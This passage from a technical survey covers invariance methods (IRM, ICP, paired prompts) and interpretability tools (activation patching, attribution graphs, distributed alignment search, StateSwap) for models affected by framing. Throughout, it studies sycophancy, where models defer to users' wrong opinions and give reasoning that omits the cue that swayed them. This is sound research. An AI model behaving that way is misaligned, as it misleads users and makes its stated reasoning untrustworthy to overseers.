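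The benchmark is a fair test of whether IRM is a better default than ERM, and the results show that IRM is not. It is weaker evidence about whether IRM can remove a known shortcut. In six of the seven image sets, the domain changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels, so there may be no shortcut of varying strength for IRM to detect. The coloured digits do have one, and on them IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%, but only with settings chosen on the test domain, which a developer facing unknown prompts can't do.

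### Which shortcuts did IRM remove from text?

In their text experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues varied the shortcuts. Besides the inserted word that followed the label, they tested shortcuts from two other sources.

For a *common cause*, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported that variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and always in the test. For *selection*, they inserted nothing and only chose which texts to include. Among film plots, for example, long romances and short thrillers made up 70% of one training environment, 90% of the other and none of the test. News articles had a similar link between length and topic, and book reviews had one between star rating and helpfulness. Each cell gives test accuracy in per cent, first for ERM and then for IRM:

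| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word that follows the label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

The film plots under selection are the most relevant to framing, because length, like tone, is a property of the whole text. The results also fit the linear theory, because a classifier with one dominant shortcut has roughly one spurious dimension, and two environments are enough to handle one.

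IRM also reduced reliance on gender in a task that involved telling two professions apart from short biographies, where names and pronouns throughout the text indicate gender. The person's gender matched the usual one for their profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing.

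With the actors' names, the strongest penalty reversed part of the effect instead of eliminating it. Putting "Adam Sandler", the name that went with bad reviews in training, into a good review raised accuracy by 5.1 points. Putting "Morgan Freeman" into a bad one still lowered it by 14.8 points, compared with 22.1 under ERM. The two effects average to a drop of only 4.9 points, which makes the classifier look more invariant than it is.

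Grunenwald and colleagues chose their main penalty weight by test accuracy, the practice that inflated IRM's results on the coloured digits. This probably matters little for the word that follows the label, since most of the weights they tried gave large gains. The common-cause results are less secure because, in the search for a weight, ERM scored higher than IRM on those shortcuts at every weight and level of label noise, the opposite of the main result.

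They also identify two conditions under which IRM should fail. The first is that a hidden cause's effect on the label changes between environments. The second is that the label shapes the text and the frequency of each label changes. As an example of the second, suppose satisfied customers are three times as likely as dissatisfied ones to write a certain message. If half of all customers are satisfied, there is a 75% chance that the writer is satisfied. If 80% are, the chance is 92%. The message means the same in both environments, but no single prediction is best for both, so IRM may discard a good feature. The experiments avoided this problem by keeping the labels balanced.

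### A habit that every environment shares

Framing is a harder case than any of these tests because language varies in many ways at once, including tone, politeness, dialect, length, layout and the apparent status of the speaker. If style affected a model's features along 500 independent directions, the linear result would require 501 environments. *TEMPER* has six emotional tones, and Golsefid's comparison has seven kinds of change. A few strong cues may cause most of the damage. Far fewer environments would then be enough to remove most of it, but they would not guarantee removing the rest.

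Adding environments doesn't help when a cue, such as users' hints, is equally reliable in all of them. IRM doesn't penalize relying on such a cue. ICP reports only the predictors that appear in every set that passes its test. The content passes alone and so does the hint, so ICP reports no predictors. This avoids a false conclusion but doesn't identify the content as the predictor to keep.

Deference can be a worse problem than an ordinary cue because it can be part of the target. Developers train chat assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies. If raters in medicine, law and programming all prefer replies that agree with them, agreement is a real cause of high ratings in every environment. Even a perfect causal method would then keep it, because the method's target is high ratings rather than truth.

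Lopez-Paz suggests using other models, retrieved documents or experiments on the world to expose errors that run through a model's whole training corpus. Someone who already suspects that a model defers to users can also build an environment in which the user is usually wrong and score the answers against the truth. But in that case the person has already identified the spurious feature, and the invariance method only removes it.

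### Pairs of prompts and written reasoning

Most of these negative results concern unpaired data, in which one environment's questions differ from another's. For framing, researchers can do better by writing the same question with and without the cue. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model, let $x$ be the clean prompt's features and $x'$ the wrapped prompt's. The difference $x' - x$ contains only spurious features. Requiring the classifier's weights $w$ to satisfy

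$$w^\top (x' - x) = 0$$

removes one spurious direction, and $d_e$ independent pairs remove them all. The number still grows with the number of spurious features, but a pair is just two prompts, whereas an environment is a whole distribution of them. The requirement also needs no correct answers, and it works even if the cue is equally reliable everywhere.

Statistical patterns in unpaired data are a poor substitute for paired data. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that no set of conditional independences guarantees counterfactual invariance, and finds that they indicate little about how close a predictor comes to it. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), which uses the same Gaussian model, points out that a classifier trained on ordinary examples from one distribution can't distinguish robust features from spurious ones,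 because both play a similar role in producing the data.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) applies the idea to images. During training, it complements the usual gradient with a corrective one, computed from a small set of image pairs that differ only in the spurious attribute, such as the background behind a bird. It doesn't need several training environments.

Training on pairs only helps with the kinds of changes the pairs include. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) proves that rewriting each example with only its most likely alternative context, instead of all possible ones, can produce a model that is not counterfactually invariant. A rewriting tool that always makes the user angry in the same way could have this effect. And if a rewrite accidentally changes the problem, training on the pair teaches the model to ignore a difference that matters.

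Written reasoning is another source of information that IRM lacked. A choice between two options gives at most one bit. Lopez-Paz argues that labels leave the mechanism badly underdetermined, while a chain of thought can expose it. A classifier that outputs only "waterbird" could be using the bird or the background, but if a model also writes that it doesn't recognise the bird but can see water, the shortcut is visible.

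This works only if the reasoning is faithful, as he acknowledges, and the models that Feng and colleagues tested usually didn't mention the biasing remark they had first leaned towards. Comparing reasoning across framings may still show where two solutions diverge, but the cue may have influenced the model even when the reasoning looks the same under both framings.

### Would enough varied data be sufficient?

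Lopez-Paz describes the *scaling hypothesis* as the main objection to the whole approach. It holds that enough data would cover every correlation under every environment, so nobody would need an explicit principle of invariance. He notes that the physicist Eugene Wigner similarly conceded that a complete description of all events would make the laws of nature less important.

Much of the evidence supports the objection. Large networks with augmented data did as well as any invariance method in DomainBed, and GPT-5.4 lost very little accuracy to emotional wording in *TEMPER*. Ordinary training can also teach a model not to rely on a cue if the data contain enough counterexamples. Suppose the content is right 75% of the time, and the hint is right 85% of the time in ordinary prompts and 10% of the time in misleading ones. If a model can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, ERM will train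 it to follow the content once misleading prompts exceed about 13% of the data, because the hint's overall reliability then falls below 75%.

But that calculation does not depend on the size of the data set. If 5% of prompts are misleading, ERM learns to follow the hint however many examples there are. More varied data helps only if it includes prompts where the hint misleads, either in sufficient proportion or with enough context for the model to recognise them.

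Lopez-Paz answers that the world keeps producing new environments, so people always use models partly outside their training conditions. This is persuasive for framing, since users will keep finding new ways to frame a question. But Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can fail in exactly those unfamiliar environments, so the argument doesn't justify relying on IRM.

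## Can interventions locate a computation that stays the same across framings?

Methods such as IRM use a model's predictions to evaluate it, so a network can satisfy them while relying on a cue. An *intervention* gives more direct evidence about the computation. Researchers change some activations while the model runs, leave the rest of the network alone, and see how the answer changes. If a model adds 2 and 2 the same way whether or not the prompt quotes an expert, changing the activations that hold the sum should change the answer the same way in both prompts.

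### Copying activations from one run to another

Chen and colleagues used activation patching to trace how a user's opinion leads a model astray. The method needs two prompts that produce different answers. For framing, these can be a clean prompt that the model gets right and a wrapped one that it gets wrong:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the wrapped prompt.
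3. Run the wrapped prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with the stored value. Everything after that component computes from the new value.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back.

A common measure, which *HydraHead* (2026) also uses, is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its rival. Write $m$ for this lead. The share of the lost lead that a patch restores is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{wrapped}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{wrapped}}}$$

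If the lead is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the wrapped prompt and 2 after patching one attention head, the patch reverses 75% of the drop.

Copying an activation in the other direction, from the wrapped run into the clean one, tests whether that activation is enough to make a correct answer wrong. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) patched in both directions, using questions with and without a user's opinion. Patching plain activations into the opinion run at one critical late layer cut a Llama model's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. So the opinion has had much of its effect by that layer. But the state at a late layer also contains the answer the model is about to give, so the swap may just copy that answer. Instead of patching, Irpan and colleagues trained models to produce the clean activations themselves.

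Patching single attention heads locates the computation more narrowly. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) did this in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a sycophancy task and a lying task with unrelated content. The heads' effects on the two tasks correlated at 0.49 to 0.93, so many of these heads probably do something more general than respond to a user's opinion.

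Other tools find different heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read activations, and found the clearest signs of sycophancy in a few middle-layer heads of a Gemma 3 model. A probe shows only that information is present, so the model may not use it. Measures of attention patterns can also miss heads that matter. In *Gotta Catch them all*, none of six such measures picked out the head most specific to sycophancy, which the researchers found only by deleting heads' outputs.

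In the same study, deleting six important heads together did only about 17% to 24% as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The paper concludes that the heads stand in for one another. Heads that work in sequence would also produce this result, because deleting the second does little once the first is gone.

Patching every head is slow. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 1,024 runs for each pair of prompts, and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* found the method impractical on its hardware for models with 32 billion parameters or more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each difference in activation by the slope of $m$ with respect to that activation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using it to choose candidates, then confirming them with exact patching. The estimate is reliable only for small differences, and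 a change of framing can change the activations a lot.

### Tracing contributions with attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues introduced the *attribution graph* in 2025 to map how information flows through a model on one prompt. The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with *transcoders*. A transcoder approximates a block's output using many often interpretable features, only a few of which are active at a time. The graph's nodes are the active features, and its links show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer's logit. A node's *influence* is its total contribution to that logit.

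In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (first titled *Toxic HallucinAItions*), Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used these graphs to study tone. They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions from ARC-Easy, GSM8K and MMLU. The addition was a polite word, a random word, or an insult at one of three levels of toxicity. Seven models had to answer in a single token.

GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 62.0% with the most toxic words, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 59.1% to 46.9%. But random words such as "banana" lowered accuracy even more, to 60.3% and 45.9% respectively. In six of the seven models, a random word lowered accuracy more than a mild insult did. Much of the effect therefore comes from the stray word rather than hostility. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

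The researchers then traced three small models, Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. For each question, they measured how much every node's activation varied across the added words. They called the most stable quarter *core* nodes, which they describe as supporting stable reasoning, and the least stable quarter *variant* nodes. These are the averages on ARC-Easy:

| Added word | Core activation | Core influence | Variant activation | Variant influence |
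|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 3.40 | 0.051 | 0.86 |
| Polite | 0.168 | 2.48 | 0.106 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.190 | 2.52 | 0.130 | 1.32 |
| Mild insult | 0.191 | 2.69 | 0.109 | 1.04 |
| Highly toxic | 0.172 | 2.58 | 0.134 | 1.46 |

The core is less stable than its name suggests. It lost about as much activation after a polite word as after a highly toxic one, although the drop was statistically significant only for medium and high toxicity. Core nodes are also more stable than other nodes partly by definition, because the researchers chose them for their low variance. Influence is a fairer test because the researchers didn't use it to choose the nodes. It changed by an average of 40% in core nodes, 45% in random nodes and 49% in variant nodes, but on MMLU it changed less in variant nodes than in core nodes.

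Variant nodes may also include features that detect the added word. The most active features often matched that word, with one responding to "please" and another to "idiot". Any model that reads its whole prompt will have such features, so their activation is not a sign of failure, but their growing influence on the answer is more worrying.

Even if the core did stay the same, the answer could change, because the logits add up contributions from many components. Suppose the core adds 2 to the correct answer's lead and everything else subtracts 0.5, leaving a lead of 1.5. If a hostile word makes everything else subtract 2.4, the lead becomes −0.4 and the model gives the wrong answer, although the core still adds 2. The answer can also change because the core works correctly on a corrupted input, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest happens with a user's opinion, or because the core itself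 weakens, as it did in the table.

These explanations call for different remedies, and attribution graphs alone can't tell them apart. Shimgekar and colleagues did not intervene on the nodes. Restoring the variant nodes to their clean values would test whether those nodes cause the errors. If this brought back the correct answer while the core stayed the same, competing contributions would be the likely cause.

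### Swapping a variable

Activation patching shows that a component matters, but not what it represents. *Causal abstraction* starts with a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does. Researchers change a variable in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first calculates $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Take two prompts, a *base* and a *source*:

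- Base: 2 + 3 + 4, so $S = 5$ and the answer is 9.
- Source: 6 + 1 + 5, so $S = 7$ and the answer is 12.

We then run the base prompt, but replace the activations thought to hold $S$ with those from the source. If the model follows the algorithm and these activations do hold $S$, it should answer 7 + 4 = 11. Neither prompt has 11 as its answer, so the model can't produce it by copying a finished answer. If the activations held the final answer, the result would be 12. If they held nothing relevant, it would be 9. If the model added the last two numbers first and the activations held that sum, it would be 2 + 6 = 8.

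This swap is an *interchange intervention*. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA).

A network rarely stores a variable in a single unit. Suppose one unit stores $0.6S + 0.8c$ and another stores $0.8S - 0.6c$. Their values are 6.2 and 1.6 in the base run, and 8.2 and 2.6 in the source run. Copying only the first unit from the source run changes both $S$ and $c$ and gives a total of 11.8. But $S$ equals 0.6 times the first unit plus 0.8 times the second. Moving the base activations along that direction until $S$ is 7, its value in the source run, gives 7.4 and 3.2, which leaves $c$ at 4 and makes the total 11.

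Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find such directions. If the rows of $Q$ are the chosen directions, at right angles and of length 1, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only $Q$, by gradient descent, so that the swapped runs give the answers the algorithm predicts. In two experiments on small networks, Geiger and colleagues found directions that matched their algorithms perfectly. But an apparent variable for whether one word implies another could be split into representations of the words themselves. A successful swap may therefore move something more basic than the variable the researchers intended. Other algorithms may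 also fit, a problem that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied an extended version of DAS to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two bounds. One candidate algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, then outputs "yes" if both are true. Suppose the base prompt has a price of $3.50 and bounds of $1.30 and $8.55, while the source prompt has a price of $2.00 and bounds of $4.00 and $8.00. If Alpaca uses this algorithm, copying the result of the first check from the source should make it output "no" for the base prompt, even though $3.50 is in range.

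Alpaca answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly. At the best location, swaps of the two checks gave the predicted answer 86% of the time. The best results for two other algorithms were 70% for one based on the midpoint between the bounds and 72% for one that treated the pair of bounds as a single variable. Replacing the learned directions with random ones reduced the result for the two checks to 53%.

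### A test across framings

DAS makes it possible to test mechanism invariance directly. Researchers would find a variable under one framing, then intervene on it under others:

1. Take clean prompts that the model answers correctly, and learn $Q$ from them.
2. Freeze $Q$. Swap the variable between two different questions that share the same wrapper, such as an angry tone, and compare the IIA with that on clean prompts.
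3. Where the model gets a wrapped prompt wrong, swap the variable between the clean and wrapped versions of that question.
4. Repeat the test with random directions and with an untrained network, to see how well chance would do.

The two questions in the second step must have different values of the variable. Otherwise the swap changes nothing, and a model that ignores the variable will pass the test.

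The third step helps locate an error. Suppose an expert's remark makes the model say that 2 + 3 + 4 is 10. If copying $S$ from the clean run into the wrapped run restores the answer 9, the remark probably corrupted $S$, while the rest of the addition still works. If copying $S$ from the wrapped run into the clean run leaves the answer at 9, $S$ was probably correct, and the remark caused the error elsewhere or later.

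Wu and colleagues carried out the first two steps for some harmless changes. They learned directions for the two price checks with one prompt template, then put one of 20 irrelevant passages in front of the prompt. The IIA fell from 86% to 83%, and Alpaca's own accuracy was 84%. The IIA was also 83% when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". In that test, the swap stopped working well only in the last few layers at the final token, where the model combines its result with the words of the answer. In a simpler version with one check, directions learned for one pair of price bounds worked equally well for another.

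Testing for transfer across framings also helps rule out directions that DAS finds by accident. Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of up to 69% in a network with random weights, but the IIA fell to zero on every test with a changed prompt. A computation that passes the test across framings is therefore more invariant and less likely to be an accidental finding.

These results come from one small model from 2023 and a question with two possible answers. The irrelevant passages had no emotional tone and did not recommend an answer. Chen and colleagues did something like the third step for a user's opinion, but they copied the whole residual stream at one position rather than a specific variable. None of these studies included the full test for an angry tone or a misleading remark.

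### Causal components can depend on the format

A component can affect a model's output in every framing without representing the same thing in each. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) looked for attention heads that represent a relation between words, such as "is the opposite of". Four models were shown a few examples of seven such relations in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

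They ranked the heads in two ways. For the first ranking, they patched each head's average output from prompts with proper examples into prompts with scrambled ones, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. For the second, they checked whether a head's outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. The top 20 heads in the two rankings had one head in common in Llama 3.1 8B, none in Llama 3.1 70B and four in Qwen 2.5 7B. Patching from one format into another found the same heads as the first ranking, not the format-independent heads from the second.

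The causal heads' outputs encoded the prompt format as well as the relation. In one test, the researchers added up the heads' outputs from prompts about opposites and inserted the sum while Llama 3.1 70B was completing "salty". With outputs from English prompts, the causal heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. With outputs from multiple-choice prompts, they raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with one. The format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points with outputs from English prompts and by 35 points with outputs from multiple-choice prompts.

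Given this result, the components with the largest effects may not be the invariant core. But the result may not apply to tone. Heads close to the output have to distinguish multiple-choice questions from open ones because the two require different outputs, whereas an angry question requires the same output as a calm one.

The components a model uses can also depend on smaller changes in wording. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The components GPT-2 used depended strongly on the order of the names, while those Pythia 160M used depended on finer changes in wording. Both models are very small by current standards. An analyst who averages over many prompts could therefore report one mechanism where the model has several.

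### Exchanging states between two ways of asking

*StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) exchanged activations between two framings. The model had to reason step by step and pick the correct options under one prompt, and pick the wrong ones under the other. The two lists should differ, but both depend on the same knowledge of which options are correct.

The researchers added an untrained, meaningless token to the end of each prompt, where its activations can gather information from everything before it. The token's activations were most distinct between the two framings in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B. The researchers then ran each prompt again and replaced the token's activations in those layers with the ones from the other framing.

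These are the accuracies before and after the swap, in per cent, on 4,607 questions from MMLU and 1,015 from a Chinese medical exam:

| Model and test | Asked for correct options | Asked for wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medical | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 |
| GLM-4-9B, medical | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 |

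The model was also more consistent across the two framings in which questions it got right. Gao and colleagues counted how many wrong options the model ruled out before and after the swap. On MMLU, Qwen ruled out more after the swap in 7.3% of cases and fewer in 7.2%. For GLM on the medical exam, the figures were 15.2% and 11.4%. Across models and tests, the swap changed the count in 14% to 27% of cases.

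Several controls support the claim that the swapped activations matter. In a separate scoring test, adding the token without swapping anything changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Swapping activations at the last ordinary token of the prompt left the replies almost unchanged, with a median similarity to the originals of 0.98, where 1 means identical. Swapping them at the added token gave a median of 0.88. Replacing the added token's activations with zeros or with those of a randomly chosen case disrupted the replies more, with medians of 0.66 and 0.62.

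It is less clear what the swap transfers. If the activations mainly encoded the instruction to find wrong options, inserting them into a prompt that asks for correct options should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose in both directions. The model may benefit from a second reading of the question. Swapping activations between two wordings of the same instruction would test this, because the model would get a second reading without a change of framing. Gao and colleagues used two wordings of each instruction but do not report such a swap.

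The swap also replaces the token's entire state in the chosen layers, so it can't separate a shared representation of the answer from features of the framing. *StateSwap* shows that activations that differ between framings affect the answer. This is good evidence that the model's mechanism is not fully invariant, but it doesn't isolate the invariant part.

### Directions that follow meaning and ignore wording

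In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) tried to separate the part of a representation that changes with meaning from the part that changes with wording. They built 1,400 groups of 41 sentences, each containing an original sentence, 20 paraphrases, 10 sentences with a changed detail and 10 on a different topic. For the original "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?", one sentence with a changed detail is about France's national currency, and one on a different topic is about the longest river in South America. Some paraphrases switch between formal and casual style, which is the closest the data come to a change of tone.

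For each group, the researchers measured how far the final token's activation moved from that of the original sentence. They then looked for directions $v$ with a high ratio

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^{\top} S_{\text{meaning}}\, v}{v^{\top} S_{\text{wording}}\, v}$$

The numerator is the average squared movement along $v$ when the meaning changes, and the denominator is the same average for paraphrases. If these are 4 and 0.1, the ratio is 40, and $v$ responds far more to meaning than to wording. The paper calls the directions with the highest ratios the invariant part of the representation. The separation was strongest in the middle and late layers.

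The causal test ran the original sentence but replaced only its invariant part with that of another sentence. The resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. In nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, the average divergence was between 0.03 and 0.05 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, between 0.34 and 0.43 when it came from a sentence in the same group with a different meaning, and about 0.98 when it came from another group.

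These results fit an invariant representation, but some of the contrast comes from how the directions were chosen. Activations along these directions barely differ between paraphrases, so swapping that part changes the network's state only slightly, and almost any change that small would have little effect on the output. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the directions on held-out sentences, which guards against overfitting but not against this problem. Comparing swaps of equal size along different directions would be a stronger test.

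The remaining part of the representation, which should contain only wording, also affects the output. Swapping it within a group shifted the model's predictions about as much for paraphrases as for sentences with a different meaning. The researchers conclude that it probably still contains some meaning. Another explanation is that wording influences what the model says next. That would be harmless if only the phrasing of the reply changed, but their measure can't distinguish a change in phrasing from a change of answer.

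The directions are also specific to one group of sentences, so those that keep a question about France stable can't be used to filter out tone in a question about arithmetic.

### Using causal variables to predict errors

If a model's correct answers depend on a particular internal variable, its failures on unfamiliar prompts should often coincide with a failure to compute that variable. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this, mostly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used DAS to locate variables in five tasks, including Wu and colleagues' price question, and tried to use them to predict whether the model's answers were right.

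Their first method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether a variable can still do its job when it is moved to another prompt. Suppose the variable holds the country in which a city lies, and the model answers "France" to an unusually worded question about Lyon. The researchers copy the variable into several ordinary prompts about other cities, which the model is known to handle correctly. If the model now answers "France" to nine out of ten of them, the score is

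$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i^{\text{swapped}} = y^{\text{test}}\,\big] = 0.9$$

where $k$ is the number of ordinary prompts and $y^{\text{test}}$ is the answer to the unusual one. A high score suggests that the answer came from the usual mechanism. Averaging over several prompts reduces the influence of everything else they contain.

The second method, *value probing*, needs no swaps once DAS has located the variable. It trains a classifier to predict the variable's value from the activations, and uses high classifier confidence as a sign that the model's answer is right.

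Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes trained to recognise correct answers. They changed the prompts in ten ways, such as adding typos, rephrasing the template or inserting distracting text. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

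Counterfactual simulation scored highest in eight of the ten cases and averaged 13.84% higher than earlier methods. When the price question used a lira sign instead of a dollar sign, simulation scored 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's confidence in its answer. An ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt also scored 0.63, down from 0.96 on unchanged prompts. Simulation had a smaller advantage when the researchers added distracting text to MMLU questions, scoring 0.81, compared with 0.77 for confidence and 0.69 for the probe. On longer prompts about Harry Potter, confidence scored 0.93 and simulation scored 0.86.

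Value probing scores varied from 0.61 to 0.87. On the lira prompts, simulation scored 0.86 when the researchers extracted the model's yes or no from its reply, but only 0.62 when they used the probabilities of the first few tokens instead.

The fairest comparison of causal and other features applies the same ordinary probe to both. Averaged over the ten changes, the probe scored 0.71 on the last token of the prompt and 0.78 on the causal variable. In four of the ten, on MMLU and Harry Potter, the two scores were almost identical. Using the causal variable therefore helps, but much of simulation's advantage must come from testing what the variable does.

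This approach could detect some failures caused by framing. If a misleading remark overrides a correctly computed variable late in the network, transplanting the variable will not reproduce the wrong answer, and the score will be low. But if the remark corrupts the variable itself, as an opinion seems to do in Chen and colleagues' experiments, transplanting it may reproduce the wrong answer and give a high score. Detecting that failure requires comparing the variable's values in the wrapped and clean prompts.

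## What do such interventions prove about a mechanism?

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations, swap the activations along it between prompts, and see the answer change as predicted in both calm and angry prompts. They might report that "this direction carries the answer independently of tone". *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that such wording can express claims of very different strength. The researchers compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

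### One sentence, three claims

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*, which has three levels: association (do two things occur together?), intervention (does changing one change the other?) and counterfactual (in this case, would the outcome have been different?). Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level.

Researchers should also state an *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and an *intervention class*, the set of changes to the model that they consider. The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. A quantity is *identifiable* if every explanation in that set gives it the same value. For example, tests on calm prompts alone can't distinguish a direction that ignores tone from one that depends on it.

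Let $z$ be the activation's coordinate along the direction, $y$ the model's answer and $t$ the tone. As a claim about association, the sentence about tone means that

$$P(y \mid z, t) = P(y \mid z)$$

Applied to an internal direction, IRM's condition requires that if $z = 2$ goes with answer (A) in 90% of calm prompts, it also does so in 90% of angry ones. Researchers can check this by recording activations under both tones. But the model may not use a direction that meets the condition, because that direction may hold only a copy of information that later layers read from elsewhere.

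As a claim about intervention, the sentence concerns the average effect of setting $z$ to a new value $z'$ taken from a prompt with the answer (A):

$$\tau_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\,m(x;\ \mathrm{do}(z := z')) - m(x)\ \big|\ t\,\big]$$

Here $m$ is the lead of (A) over (B) on prompt $x$, and "do" marks a value the researchers impose. To test the claim that $\tau$ is the same for calm and angry prompts, they need to make swaps under both tones. If the lead rises by 3 each time, the direction can control the answer under the tones tested.

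Joshi and colleagues point out that such an intervention shows only that changing the direction is sufficient to change the answer. Calling the direction *the* mechanism also implies that the model needs it and has no alternative. Deleting the information along the direction partly tests whether the model needs it, but a model with a backup may still answer correctly, even if it relied on that direction when nothing was deleted.

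Averages can also hide differences between prompts. The swap might add 3 to the lead on every calm prompt, but add 6 on half of the angry ones and nothing on the rest. The counterfactual claim is about a single angry prompt that the model got wrong, and whether the model would have answered it correctly if $z$ had held its calm value and everything else had stayed the same.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without controlled data. Part of this problem is easier in language models than in medicine, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Deciding what should stay the same is harder. If researchers replace an activation that signals anger with a calm value, later layers still receive other signs of anger alongside it, a combination that may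 never occur naturally. The result may then reflect how they made the swap, such as where they got the new value.

### What the data must vary

Swapping a direction is informative about tone only if the direction represents nothing else. *Causal representation learning* studies when data determine the hidden variables behind them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of the *sparse shift autoencoder*, described in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025). It subtracts the activations of one text in a pair from those of the other and learns to describe each difference with few numbers.

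Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Changing the tone of a text adds (2, 1) to it, and changing the topic adds (1, 2). If some pairs of texts differ only in tone and others only in topic, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are the only two directions that describe each pair's difference with a single number. The method doesn't determine which direction people would call "tone", or whether one unit of tone is (2, 1) or (4, 2). These ambiguities, called permutation and scaling, are harmless because each direction still changes only one concept.

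If tone and topic always change together by these amounts, every difference lies along the direction (3, 3). The data therefore cannot show whether tone contributed (2, 1), (3, 0) or some other part, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would not help.

A method may also recover only mixtures of the concepts. It might return (3, 3), which is tone plus topic, and (1, −1), which is tone minus topic. Adding either direction to the activations would change both concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* shows that, in general, each such direction can change every concept that varied in the data. Separating the concepts requires pairs that differ in one concept at a time.

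If every angry prompt in a data set also recommends a wrong answer, researchers cannot use those prompts to distinguish a direction for anger from one for disagreement. To test the claim about tone, they therefore need pairs of prompts in which only the tone changes and pairs in which only the recommended answer changes. The rewritten arithmetic problems in *TEMPER* are an attempt at the first kind.

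### Consistency does not single out knowledge

Researchers have also tried to find what a model knows without any labels, by looking for a direction that obeys the rules of logic. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

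1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for each version, and normalize the two groups separately to remove the obvious difference between "Yes" and "No".
3. Train a probe to turn the activations into a probability that the answer is true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No".
4. Adjust the probe to minimize the sum, over all questions, of

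$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

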